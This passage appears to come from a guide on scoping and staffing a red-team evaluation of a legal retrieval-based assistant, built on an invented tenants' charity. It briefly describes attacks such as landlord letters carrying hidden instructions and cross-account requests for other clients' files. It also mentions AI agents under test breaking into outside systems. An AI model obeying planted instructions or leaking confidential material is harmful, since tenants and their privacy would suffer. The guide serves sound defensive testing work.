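A formal red-team keeps testing and repair apart. The developer repairs faults only after the testers have counted them, and gives the repaired system a new version number before the retest. Development usually mixes the two, as it did with AVA in Alaska. According to the 17 February 2026 episode of Court Leader's Advantage, a podcast on court management, the team put each question to AVA, recorded the question and the response, and judged accuracy and clarity. The developer, LawDroid, then refined the responses, and after several rounds the team cut its list from 91 questions to 15 for continued quality control. This is a sensible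 way to improve a chatbot, but a score on those 15 questions would overstate AVA's performance because LawDroid had already refined the responses to them.

The freeze is harder to keep when real people already use the system. If the testers find on the second day that the old leaflet is misleading tenants, the charity should withdraw it from the live service that afternoon but leave it in the testers' copy until the count is complete. The scope has to allow for this, or somebody will delay an urgent repair to protect the test.

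### Permitted uses and users

Testers cannot judge an answer without knowing what the deployer wants the system to do. One tester in Singapore's assurance sandbox said companies have to carefully define good behaviour as well as bad, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*.

The questions on the Alaska Court System's page *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* are a good starting list of things to test. They include whether AVA can review a will, whether it has information about estates outside Alaska, whether users may tell it personal or financial details, and whether the court keeps a copy of their questions. A tester can try to get a will reviewed, or ask about an estate in another state, and compare the result with what the court has told the public.

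The invented charity lets registered tenants ask about eviction, rent and repairs, and upload letters and notices. The assistant should not draft tribunal documents or advise on welfare benefits or immigration. Tenants will ask about benefits anyway, because problems with benefits are often why someone facing eviction is behind with the rent. The testers therefore ask about benefits too, and check that the assistant passes the question to the solicitor.

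The Japanese guide suggests inventing typical users to help identify risks. The charity's invented users include a tenant with limited English, one who has misread the date on the notice, and one who mentions the important fact only in the third message. A test team of fluent, well-organised lawyers would be unlikely to write messages like theirs.

### Harms, attackers and accidents

For each harm, the scope should say who would be affected. If the charity writes only "inaccurate output", the testers cannot tell whether a misspelt street name matters as much as a wrong deadline.

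*From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends defining the attackers as specifically as possible, using evidence such as threat reports and system records. Common failures it lists include speculating without such evidence and overlooking easier ways to reach the same goal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which concerns high-end AI security, suggests that the test team should match the attacker in expertise, size, time and initial access. Imitating a well-funded state means giving testers insider credentials and physical access to buildings. A tenants' charity does not need this. Its more likely attackers are a landlord who writes a letter knowing that the tenant will upload it, and a violent former partner who opens an ordinary account to find out where someone now lives.

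Some of the worst events need no attacker, such as the old leaflet, or a member of staff saving a client's letter in the part of the corpus that the system searches for every tenant's question. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025) includes a similar accident in its worked example of a RAG chatbot for internal business documents. An administrator uploads a file that users should not see, and the guide rates both the feasibility and the impact as high.

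The charity combines all this in a scope matrix, which is also invented. "User" means the person using the system when the failure occurs, who is not always the victim.

| Harm | User | System component | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant misses the deadline to challenge an eviction | Tenant using everyday words | Corpus, retriever, model | Deadline questions in lay wording, including periods that have changed |
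| Tenant gives up a valid defence | Tenant who reveals the key fact late | Query rewriting, model | Conversations in which the third message changes the answer |
| Tribunal receives a false or outdated authority | Solicitor who copies a citation | Model, citations, web page | Check each citation against the source and its current status |
| One client's material reaches another | Former partner with an ordinary account | Access controls, retriever, stored conversations | Requests from one test account for details held in another's file |
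| Landlord's letter changes the advice | Tenant who uploads the letter | Prompt assembly, filters, model | Letters containing hidden or open instructions |
| Tenant gets no usable help | Tenant with limited English | Filters, model | Ordinary questions that the assistant should answer |
| Wrong answer passes review | Solicitor with five minutes | Human review | Known wrong answers mixed with correct ones |

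A matrix like this makes gaps easy to see. If no row mentions the web page or the review, the testers have probably gone back to testing only the model. The matrix also helps divide the testers' time, which they might otherwise spend on the attacks they enjoy most. The charity gives most of that time to the first four rows.

### What access the testers get

The assistant is already in use, but the charity chooses to test an isolated copy. Testing the live service would include its real defences, traffic and monitoring. However, the Japanese guide warns that such tests may slow the service and set off its defences, and that hostile input can degrade a system that learns from its users. Live testing could also affect the answers given to real tenants. A copy avoids these problems, though its results may differ from those of the live system. Before the count begins, the testers therefore put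 a few dozen harmless questions to both systems and compare the passages that each one retrieves. If the passages differ, the copy is a poor match for the live system.

Choosing between real and synthetic client files is harder. Real files contain bad scans, misspelt names and multiple versions of the same letter, all of which can cause retrieval errors. They also contain confidential information that the testers would have to read. Synthetic files expose nobody, and the testers can plant a unique detail in each, such as a dog's name. If that detail appears in another account's answer, they know which file it came from.

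Synthetic files risk being too tidy. A set of 20 clean and very different files would make any retriever look good, but tenancy agreements are as alike as the non-disclosure agreements on which retrieval failed in Reuter and colleagues' study. The charity therefore prepares 400 synthetic files, one for each expected user, with many based on the same two or three standard tenancy forms and some deliberately badly scanned. It keeps real client files out of the test, so the scope records that some faults only real files would reveal may survive into the pilot.

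Testers can measure the assistant's answers before or after the solicitor reviews them. Results after review are closer to what tenants would experience, but a solicitor who knows she is being tested will probably read more carefully than she would late in the pilot. A suspiciously low error rate, together with review times of 20 minutes an answer, would suggest this. The charity counts errors before review and tests the review separately at five minutes an answer. Counting errors before review could block a pilot that a good reviewer would have made safe. The charity accepts that risk because it has no evidence yet of how many errors its reviewer catches.

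Black-box testers know nothing about the system's internals, white-box testers know its design, and grey-box testers know part of it. The Japanese guide describes black-box testing as closest to a real attacker's position and white-box testing as better for checking whether defences work. For a legal RAG system, the most useful additional access is to the logs and retrieved passages, which testers need to trace a wrong answer to its cause.

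The charity therefore has its testers attack through the web page and grade the answers before they open the logs. If they saw the passages in the logs first, they might forgive a wrong answer because it matched the leaflet. They also record what access each finding required, since an attack that works only for someone who has read the system prompt is less alarming than one any tenant could use.

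### Exclusions and their reasons

Every scope leaves things out, and readers of the results need to know what and why. The charity's exclusions, invented like the rest of the example, are:

- Attacks that flood the service with requests. The model's provider limits the number of queries, and an overload could affect its other customers.
- The commercial model's training data, which neither the charity nor the developer can inspect.
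- State-backed attackers, whom the charity could not realistically resist.
- Break-ins to the office network and staff email. A penetration test will cover these before the pilot.

Leaving the last item out of scope is reasonable only if the penetration test actually takes place. If every caseworker can open every client's file from a shared mailbox, the same confidential information is easier to get that way than through any clever prompt.

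The Japanese worked example includes an exclusion that can mislead anyone who copies it. Its team listed seven risk scenarios, scored each for feasibility and impact, and dropped one in which the chatbot lets users read documents they have no right to open. They rated its impact high but its feasibility low because the environment did not manage access rights. That may be fair for an office chatbot whose users can all see the same documents. In a legal service, the same scenario means one client reading another's file, and no feasibility score would justify leaving it out. If the live system has access controls and the test copy lacks them, the deployer should add them to the test copy.

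### Severity and thresholds

The scope fixes a severity scale before anyone has a finding to defend. The example scale in the Japanese document reserves its highest impact rating for events such as complete shutdown, direct leaks of confidential information and widespread effects on users. Limited effects on specific users rate as medium. By that measure, a tenant who loses her home over a wrong date is a medium event at most, since the system ran perfectly and only one person suffered. (The document asks its readers to consider harm to users as well, and offers the scale only as an example.) The charity grades by what a person could lose:

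- Blocking: one client's material reaches another client.
- Serious: a serious legal error, as already defined.
- Moderate: a fault that costs the user time or money but no right.
- Minor: unclear wording, poor tone or a formatting fault.

The charity then sets two rules. The first is that the upper bound on the rate of serious legal errors must be below 2 per cent. The upper bound is the highest failure rate compatible with the test results at one-sided 95 per cent confidence. It is always higher than the rate the testers observe, so a handful of answers without serious errors will not satisfy the rule.

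The 2 per cent limit is a judgement, since even the EU AI Act gives no numbers for the thresholds it requires. Two per cent of 4,000 answers is 80 serious errors, which is a lot if each could cause someone to lose a right. The charity considers this tolerable only because the solicitor reads every answer. If she caught nine in ten, an assumption at this stage, eight serious errors would still reach tenants during the pilot. A charity that could not accept eight would need a lower limit or a better safeguard.

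Under the second rule, a single confirmed disclosure of one client's material to another blocks the pilot. A wrong answer may be an isolated error, but a disclosure usually means that an access control is missing or broken, so more disclosures may follow. The charity also does not think it can accept even a small rate of disclosure on behalf of the clients affected.

"Confirmed" needs a definition because models invent plausible details. The Japanese guide distinguishes between showing that an attack is possible, giving evidence that it would probably work, and demonstrating that it does work. The charity requires a demonstration, which means that either the planted detail appears in the wrong account's answer or the logs show that the system retrieved the other client's file and used it. Testers still report a suspected disclosure at once, and it stays open until someone has traced it.

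An assistant that passed every question to the solicitor would satisfy both rules but be useless. DLA Piper has found that overly strict controls can reduce a system to stock answers. The charity therefore has the testers report the share of permitted questions that the assistant declines. It sets no limit on this share because it does not yet know what would be normal.

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) offers a rubric for red-teaming scenarios that encourages evaluators to consider flexible or evolving indicators of success as the work brings new insights, whereas DLA Piper's guide *Red teaming* (2024) puts the criteria, the method and the interpretation of results into the planning. Both approaches have merit. Testers do discover harms that nobody listed, so the charity allows dated additions to the matrix while testing continues, but nobody may loosen either rule after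 seeing a result. If the upper bound came out at 2.3 per cent, for example, somebody would be tempted to argue that the limit should have been 2.5.

Publishing the thresholds makes such changes harder. IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the terms of Singapore's scheme, in which participants publish the risks they considered, their test design and the thresholds they used to separate good results from bad, while the results stay confidential. A charity could do the same at almost no cost.

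### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement set out how the testers should behave. They also protect the testers, because attacking a computer system without permission can be a crime. The charity's director, the developer and the lead tester sign the rules before the testers receive any passwords.

To protect client data, the charity's testers use only the synthetic files. If they come across real client material, they stop reading, save the minimum needed to trace the fault, and tell the solicitor. They may not paste anything from the system into an outside AI tool. For outside testers, the Japanese guide advises a contract that covers confidential information and security measures, prohibits subcontracting and allows audits where necessary. It also suggests agreeing who pays for any damage the test causes.

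The tests must not involve live third parties, so the testers send no messages to real landlords, file nothing with the tribunal and use only invented addresses. They also keep to the model provider's terms of use. The copy and any AI agent that the testers use to generate attacks connect to no other systems except the model provider's service. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' systems, in Anthropic's case during misconfigured evaluations.

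The testers halt if any of these things happens:

- Real client material appears in the copy.
- A test message reaches a real person or an outside system.
- The live service slows down or changes its behaviour.
- The testers or the charity's staff suspect that a real attack is under way.

The last condition is easy to overlook. Before testing, the deployer may switch off alerts or exclude the testers from monitoring to keep false alarms out of the logs. A real intruder could then pass for a tester. The charity gives its staff a list of the testers' accounts and working hours, and staff treat any suspicious activity outside those accounts and hours as a real intrusion until someone shows otherwise. After a halt, only the director can restart the test, and the reason goes into the record.

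The scope also lists names and telephone numbers for reporting problems. Testers tell the solicitor about problems with client data, the developer about technical failures, and the director about both. The Japanese guide advises testers to report an urgent and critical weakness immediately rather than wait for the final report. Because its system is in daily use, the charity extends this to any serious legal error that tenants could encounter in the live service. Testers report such an error the same day, even if they have tried the question only once.

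The charity should also decide in advance who will receive the written results and whether it wants to claim legal privilege for them. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* (2026) reports warnings from speakers at a US security conference that red-team records could be disclosed in a lawsuit. Copying a lawyer into emails does not make them privileged, and claiming privilege only after the testing looks like an attempt to hide the results. One speaker thought privilege especially important when an organisation decides not to repair a fault. English rules differ in detail, so the charity takes legal advice before the first test. Whatever the advice, the testers would be wise to write every entry on the assumption that a tenant's lawyer will read it out in court.

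## Choosing the testers and protecting their independence

In the invented example, the charity has written its scope and now needs someone to do the testing. The developer offers to do it for free. The charity's quality officer, who had no part in buying the assistant, could also do it. A testing firm sends a quotation, a public body offers to introduce a specialist, and a university researcher asks for a user account to test the assistant for a paper. All five could follow the scope and still report different results, because they would have different access to the system and different reasons to overlook a fault.

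### Checking independence in the contract

Working for another organisation does not by itself make a tester independent, though people often call such testers independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) separates authority over a test's design from control over resources such as computing power, funding and access to the model. In a joint exercise by government AI institutes in 2025, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Its staff are credited as co-authors, but no document shows them running a model. Adan and colleagues also used published documents to rate the independence of evaluators in twelve African projects. Those who designed a test without controlling its resources were never rated more than partially independent. Outside lawyers testing a legal AI system would have similarly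 limited independence if they wrote the questions while the developer ran them, picked the grading method and drafted the summary.

The director can check most of this in the contract, starting with who selects and pays the tester. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares today's arrangements with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that was refused a top rating by one agency could go to another. It proposes that companies pay into a common fund whose administrator chooses the evaluator. A charity cannot set up such a fund for one pilot, but it can ask a trustee who gains nothing from the launch to choose the tester, and keep a record of the firms it approached and why it rejected any of them.

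The fee should not depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this necessary but insufficient, because a tester may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. It cites a benchmark from other fields, under which a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees may threaten its independence, but questions whether the figure suits such a small market. A testing firm with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each. The charity should at least ask what percentage of the firm's fees it provides and publish the answer in the report. Paying for each fault found would instead encourage testers to look where faults are easy to find, and give them little reason to record the unsuccessful attempts needed to calculate a failure rate.

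The testers should write the questions that count towards the result and decide how to grade the answers, within the severity scale that the scope has fixed. They need to keep the questions private. If the tests run on the developer's servers, the developer can read each question as it arrives and quickly fix that one answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments in which the audited company can neither observe nor influence the tests. The charity can come close to this by hosting the copy itself and locking the developer out of its logs until the count is complete.

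When the draft report is ready, the charity and the developer may suggest corrections to factual errors. The lead tester decides which corrections to accept, prints the rejected ones in an appendix and signs the final report. The contract also has to settle who may publish the report, which depends partly on any claim to legal privilege.

Finally, the director should ask what else the tester sells. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, much as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stops financial auditors from providing certain other services to their clients. A firm that sells filters has a reason to find the faults that filters fix, while one that hopes to sell monthly monitoring has a reason to want the pilot to go ahead. The charity therefore bars its testers from bidding for either kind of work for a year. They may still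 describe a fault and the evidence that would show it had been fixed, which Kalkar and colleagues consider part of an evaluator's job.

### What each kind of tester sees and misses

| Tester | Sees | Tempted to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's team | Every component, past faults, planned changes | Faults that need a redesign; questions the designers never imagined |
| Separate team inside the deployer | How clients and caseworkers behave; complaints | Faults that embarrass colleagues or delay a launch the director wants |
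| Paid outside firm | Failures in other clients' systems, plus whatever the contract opens up | Faults that could cost it the next contract; points of local law |
| Tester matched or appointed by a public body | Much the same, or more if the body can demand access | If matched, the same as a paid firm; if appointed, faults outside the body's remit |
| Unpaid outside researchers | Usually only what an ordinary user sees | Dull or familiar faults that would not make a paper |

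The developer's free offer is worth accepting as preparation. Its team will find basic faults, such as a broken upload button, faster than anyone else, which avoids paying outsiders to find them. The quality officer is further from the product but reports to the director who wants the pilot. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too close to the company to provide credible assurance on their own, even when the company calls them independent.

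Unpaid researchers are the freest of the five to say what they like, but Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where participants raised legal protection for outside evaluators as one of the needs. Unpaid researchers also have no duty to finish before the charity decides. The charity could give the university researcher written permission and an account on the test copy, and treat anything she finds as a lead for the testers to follow up.

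A public body has much more influence when it appoints a tester than when it only makes introductions. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can require a "skilled person" review of a firm it regulates. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for AI. Some American states are starting with lists of approved evaluators. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but it does not require anyone to hire a designated organisation. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five approved bodies, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. That may attract law firms, but it also makes the choice of evaluator more sensitive, because a lenient evaluator could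 help defeat an injured client's claim.

### Singapore's pairings

Singapore's assurance sandbox began with a pilot that paired 17 deployers of AI applications with 16 specialist testers between February and May 2025. The AI Verify Foundation tries to match each deployer with a tester that has relevant experience. Testers must offer AI testing as a product or service, show technical expertise and understand the difference between testing an application and testing its underlying model. The tester always runs the tests, on its own premises or the deployer's, and neither the foundation nor IMDA takes part.

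The payment arrangements are less straightforward. The introduction is free, but the tester may charge, especially if it has already tested one application for free. IMDA has been working towards paying part of the fee through the deployer, with preference for testing done in Singapore. It presents the scheme to testers as a way to meet potential customers. Regulators may observe unless a participant objects.

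This solves a small deployer's problem of finding a competent tester, and it gives the tester final control over running the tests. It does much less to prevent leniency, since a tester who hopes to win a customer has the same reason to please as any other paid firm. The list of risks that participants publish offers only limited protection against leniency. A charity outside Singapore could copy the best part by asking a law school or an umbrella body for advice charities to propose two or three testers, and choosing only from those.

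### What access lets a tester conclude

An independent tester can still produce a weak report if it has too little access. An evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show amounts to "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", according to a source quoted by Kalkar and colleagues. Even legal authority may not secure enough access. They report that Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data from its own automated system, failed to give the state's auditor complete and timely data, which hampered later audits. A deployer should therefore secure the testers' access in its contract with the developer before it hires them.

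Suppose the testers in the invented example get only a tenant's account. They can report that six of the 40 answers about deadlines were wrong, how serious the error was and which wordings produced it. That is enough to delay the pilot, but the testers cannot guide a repair because they cannot tell whether the leaflet or the model was at fault. They might recommend a better model, which would probably leave five of the six failures in place.

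Testers who can see the retrieved passages can tell those five from the sixth. They can also spot answers that were right by luck. If the model says 14 days although it never received the amended section, it may have learned the new limit in training, and a different model might not know it. A tester who sees only the answer would count it as a success.

Testing confidentiality depends even more on the logs of the test copy. The planted dog's name proves a disclosure only if it appears in an answer, but testers can also see from the logs when the system has used another client's file without repeating any recognisable detail. Without the logs, they can still show that client files leak, but they have much weaker grounds for reporting that none do.

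Testers also need the frozen configuration, so that readers know which system the results describe. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page, asks evaluators to specify the configuration in their reports. The model's name is not enough, because the same model's capabilities can differ materially between providers. If the copy runs on one provider and the pilot on another, the pilot's rate could be higher or lower than six in 40.

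The testers could learn from the live service's logs how often tenants ask about deadlines, but the charity keeps real client material out of the test. Its solicitor, who is already allowed to read the logs, can count these questions and give the testers totals without names.

Access also includes time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time and information should reduce both missed faults and false alarms, since evaluators can rerun tests and check surprising results. Query limits may also leave evaluators with too few answers to calculate a reliable rate.

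Developers have reasonable objections to giving testers full access. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each tester's role requires, and one member of staff to handle requests. If the developer still refuses, the testers should be able to report that the evidence is insufficient. Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a valid finding, so that nobody gains by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues would go further and draw an adverse conclusion if the developer refuses without good reason. Under the charity's contract, any row of the scope matrix marked "not assessed" does not count as a pass.

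### Proposals written for bigger companies

Most proposals for outside testing concern frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The people who write these proposals tend to have a stake in the outcome. Several of Kalkar's and Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, and would benefit from more demand for evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum represents the companies being evaluated. Predictably, the evaluators want more access and the companies want more discretion. A deployer can use ideas from both sides' proposals.

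Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Usual length | What auditors see | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of a system; a few private documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
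| 2, moderate | Months | Part of the system's internals; decision records; staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models in full, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

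The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

The levels fit a legal assistant badly. They rise with the auditor's ability to rule out deception by a whole company, whereas the charity wants to know whether one product gives tenants the right date. The charity's exercise would last about as long as a level 1 audit and examine retrieval in more depth than level 1 requires, but it would hardly examine the language model's developer. The charity should not put a level on its report. The sample conclusion that comes with each level, and the list of what the auditors could not have detected, are more useful to it than the level numbers. The level 1 sample also gives the length of the evaluation and the kind of access. The charity's testers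 could write, for example, that in three weeks with access to the test copy's logs they found no disclosure between accounts, and that they did not examine real client files.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) divides third-party assessment into three functions. Confirmation means checking the developer's own tests, by repeating them or reviewing the method and reasoning. Robustness means applying different methods, including attacks. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff. These distinctions help when a developer says that outsiders have already assessed its product. If the outsiders only confirmed that its 200 test questions were scored correctly, they may never have asked the system a question in a tenant's words. An expert who helped the developer design its tests was supplementing its team, however the developer describes the work.

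The charity needs robustness above all. Confirmation is cheaper and works well for results close to a threshold, which the Frontier Model Forum's report calls natural candidates for repetition. But the report describes what member firms do or have considered, and is not a standard. It leaves out regulatory compliance and general performance tests, so it offers little help in judging whether a legal answer is right.

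A third document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, has official backing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published it in July 2026. The network has ten members, including the UK, Singapore, the United States and the European Union, and UK AISI describes the document as its first best-practice guidance. The guidance covers tests that software runs and grades, mostly with existing sets of questions. It expressly excludes red-teaming and assessments that need expert judgement, so a firm's claim to follow it does not show that the firm can red-team a legal assistant.

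Some of its advice still applies. Evaluators should keep full logs and settings, and compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. They should not use the questions for the final result to adjust their method. The network's rule of thumb is to use 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for adjustment, but that would waste most of the questions a charity can afford to have lawyers write. It is simpler to give the developer a small practice set and withhold all the questions that count towards the final result.

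The closest fit is probably AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. METR, which itself evaluates AI models, mentions in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its staff contributed to the standard. According to Adan and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access, computing power and time, as well as freedom over scope, methods and the presentation of results. Brundage and colleagues add that payment may not depend on the findings and that evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Kalkar and colleagues cite its rule that people step aside if they or an immediate family member directly own shares in the company under evaluation.

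A small deployer could copy nearly all of this into a two-page contract. However, Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time and presupposes an evaluator who already has access. It does not settle whether the same testers can return when the developer changes the model in week six of a pilot, so the charity keeps its testers' access open until the pilot ends.

### The team

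No single profession can carry out the charity's scope. Its invented team has:

- two housing lawyers qualified in the jurisdiction, who work for neither the charity nor the developer
- a security tester, for hidden instructions, access controls and requests for other people's files
- a measurement specialist, who plans the number of tests and keeps the record of every attempt
- six former tenants, among them people with limited English and people who use only a phone, paid for their time

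The lawyers must know the local law as it stands on the test date. An expert in another country's tenancies might accept 28 days without question. Two lawyers are better than one because they can grade separately and compare results. The charity can also add a few answers with known errors to the ones they grade. A lawyer who misses three of ten planted errors has probably missed some real ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar check for AI evaluators, using hidden cases during routine work.

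Smaller teams tend to drop the measurement specialist, and often regret it when they have screenshots of alarming answers but no record of how many questions the testers asked. The former tenants supply the untidy wording that lawyers seldom write. Kalkar and colleagues cite an accessibility framework that would include people with disabilities in red teams and test products in homes and workplaces. For this assistant, that means testing it at home on an old phone, with the eviction notice at hand.

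Outside testers also have views that can affect their grading. A housing lawyer who thinks no chatbot should advise tenants may grade harshly, and a security tester who loves the technology may grade too leniently. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have opinions, as long as those opinions do not decide the findings in advance. A fixed severity scale and a record of disagreements between graders help prevent this.

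One person should be responsible for the whole exercise. Brundage and colleagues recommend a lead auditor who coordinates specialist subcontractors and is accountable for the conclusions. They would let a recent employee of the audited company do a narrow technical task but not lead the team. The Japanese guide, however, advises contracts that prohibit subcontracting, to protect confidential information. The charity can satisfy both recommendations by naming every team member in the contract and allowing no others.

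### Dividing the work between insiders and outsiders

Developers often object, with some reason, that outsiders do not know the product or the field. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a subject, and fewer still are likely to know housing law. An outside firm using a standard catalogue of attacks could spend a week trying to elicit offensive language and never test the assistant's answers about legal deadlines.

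The opposite objection, that insiders grade themselves, is too familiar to need much argument, but it is the more serious of the two.

A developer's wish to see its product launched is much harder to correct than an outsider's ignorance, which is fairly easy to fix by adding a housing lawyer to the team. The people who have that wish may not notice it.

The two objections also concern different parts of the work. Insiders know where to look, and outsiders are better placed to decide what counts as a failure. The charity divides the tasks accordingly:

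- Before the test, the developer explains how the system works, and the caseworkers list recent changes in the law, past complaints and the answers they distrust.
- The outside lawyers use those lists but write the counted questions themselves, and show them to nobody at the charity or the developer.
- The outside team runs the tests and grades the answers. The developer answers technical questions through one named contact.
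- After the count, the developer gets the logs, tries to reproduce each failure and may dispute it in writing. The lead tester decides, and the dispute stays in the record.
- The developer makes the repairs, and the outside team retests.

The director still decides on the pilot, and whether the testers should have a veto is a separate matter.

The insiders' lists steer the outsiders towards faults that somebody already suspects, so the charity reserves about a quarter of the testing time for questions that the lawyers and former tenants think of before they see any list.

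Kalkar and colleagues would reserve independent verification for higher-risk uses, judged by factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. For a tool that sorts a law firm's incoming post, the developer's tests and a review by a sceptical colleague could be enough. Eviction advice is high-risk because a tenant who loses her home may not get it back.

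A charity that cannot afford the full team should cut the outside lawyers last. Two housing lawyers from another advice charity, working for a week on deadline questions and lost defences, would cover the most likely serious errors. The two charities could also test each other's assistants. That would give each a reason to be lenient, so they should exchange complete records of every attempt as well as their conclusions.

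## Testing whether the legal answers are right

In the invented example, the charity's two housing lawyers write every counted question and a reference answer, which is the answer a competent lawyer would give on the test date. They split the reference answer into separate claims and note the source of each one. They also include enough facts in the question that only one answer is right. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, a testing company's account of its work on a legal research tool in Singapore, warns that a small change in how a legal question is framed can change the correct answer. For example, if the question leaves out whether the tenant rents a flat or a room in the landlord's home, two lawyers could reasonably grade the same answer differently.

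The lawyers look for eight kinds of error. Some overlap, but each takes a different sort of question to bring out.

### Errors in the authorities

An invented authority is a statute, case or paragraph that does not exist. Testers can provoke one by asking for more authorities than exist, such as five tribunal decisions on a point the tribunal has decided only twice. Westlaw's AI tool invented a paragraph of the bankruptcy rules to support a claim about deadlines, which Magesh and colleagues note was probably wrong too. To confirm the error, a lawyer looks up the citation in an official source and then searches by the parties' names, since citing a real case with a mistyped number is a less serious error. The lawyer also checks a second database before calling a case invented, because a case missing from one may still exist.

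A real authority that does not support the claim is harder to notice because the link works. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a tenant that she may stay in her home during a challenge, but cites a section about rent arrears. Testers can provoke this error by asking for the source of rules that people mostly know from leaflets and websites. The lawyer then reads the cited passage and decides whether that passage alone supports the claim, which takes some discipline when the lawyer already knows the claim is true.

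To find answers that rely on repealed or overruled law, the lawyers list recent changes and ask the system about each one, preferably in words close to the old text, so that old documents such as the charity's 28-day leaflet match the question well. They also list changes that the legislature has passed but not yet brought into force, because the system may apply them too early. The lawyer confirms any error against the official text in force on 1 September. For cases, the lawyer uses a citator, which shows how later courts have treated a decision. Resaro warns that a testing method that ignores newer decisions will miss failures that a legal expert would catch immediately.

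An answer may also apply the law of the wrong place, for example by giving a tenant the 21 days that tenants have in the neighbouring country. Testers can ask about a flat in a border town, use a term found only in the neighbouring country's law, or leave out the location. The lawyer checks where the cited source applies and whether the answer names the country whose law it describes. The assistant passes if it asks where the flat is.

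### False premises, omissions and referrals

People often build a mistake into their question. A tenant who has the deadline wrong might ask, "I've got 28 days to challenge this, so which form do I need?" An answer that names the right form but doesn't correct the deadline has accepted a false premise. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) gives the example of a question that assumes the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry. The regulation contains no such rule, but many of the systems tested answered as though it did. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case with a real citation, but the opinion was written by someone else.

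The charity's caseworkers know which false assumptions tenants make, so the testers can write questions that contain them. The lawyers write down the false assumption in each question before asking it, and pass the answer only if it corrects that assumption in plain words.

An answer may omit an exception or a deadline even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the law gives lodgers less time than other tenants. The testers ask a question which mentions that the tenant shares a kitchen with the landlord, but doesn't use the word "lodger". They then ask the same question without that fact. If the advice does not change, the system has probably missed the exception. The lawyer confirms this by reading the whole section of the law and the provisions it refers to. Before the test, the lawyers mark the essential claims in each reference answer so that graders don't argue afterwards about which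 omissions matter.

Sometimes the right answer is to send the user to a lawyer. A tenant whose eviction is tomorrow needs to talk to a person, and so does one who asks about welfare benefits, which the charity's assistant should not advise on. Testers try to make the assistant miss these referrals by giving it urgent facts, disputed facts and questions outside its permitted uses. LawNet's *Introducing*, a release note for the Singapore research platform that Resaro worked on, describes its AI search as an experimental model for contract law that will attempt any question. The platform's users are mostly lawyers, who may recognise an answer outside the tool's range, but tenants usually cannot. The charity's lawyers therefore agree in advance which facts call for a referral, and check that the referral comes early in the answer and includes a way of reaching someone. A line at the end of every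 answer recommending legal advice does not count, because a tenant facing eviction tomorrow cannot tell from it that her case is different.

### The same question in other words

A system may give two tenants different legal answers to the same question because one of them made a typing mistake. In its Singapore test, Resaro varied the questions with typos, synonyms, filler words, paraphrases and changes of tone. The charity's testers can do the same, with help from the former tenants on the team.

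They first ask the original question several times, because otherwise they might blame a typo for ordinary variation.

A lawyer also has to check that the versions mean the same thing. "My landlord gave me notice on Monday" and "My landlord posted me notice on Monday" look like paraphrases, but the deadline may run from different days. The lawyer then compares the legal conclusions and ignores differences in style.

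### Faithful to the wrong sources

Faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support, detects few of these errors. Suppose the invented assistant makes six claims in its answer to the tenant who received notice on Monday and asked how long she had to fight it. The search found the old leaflet and a general guide to the tribunal, but not the amended section that governs the deadline.

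| Claim in the answer | Passage that supports it | In the reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| You can challenge the notice at the tribunal | Leaflet | Yes |
| You have 28 days | Leaflet | No, the limit is 14 days |
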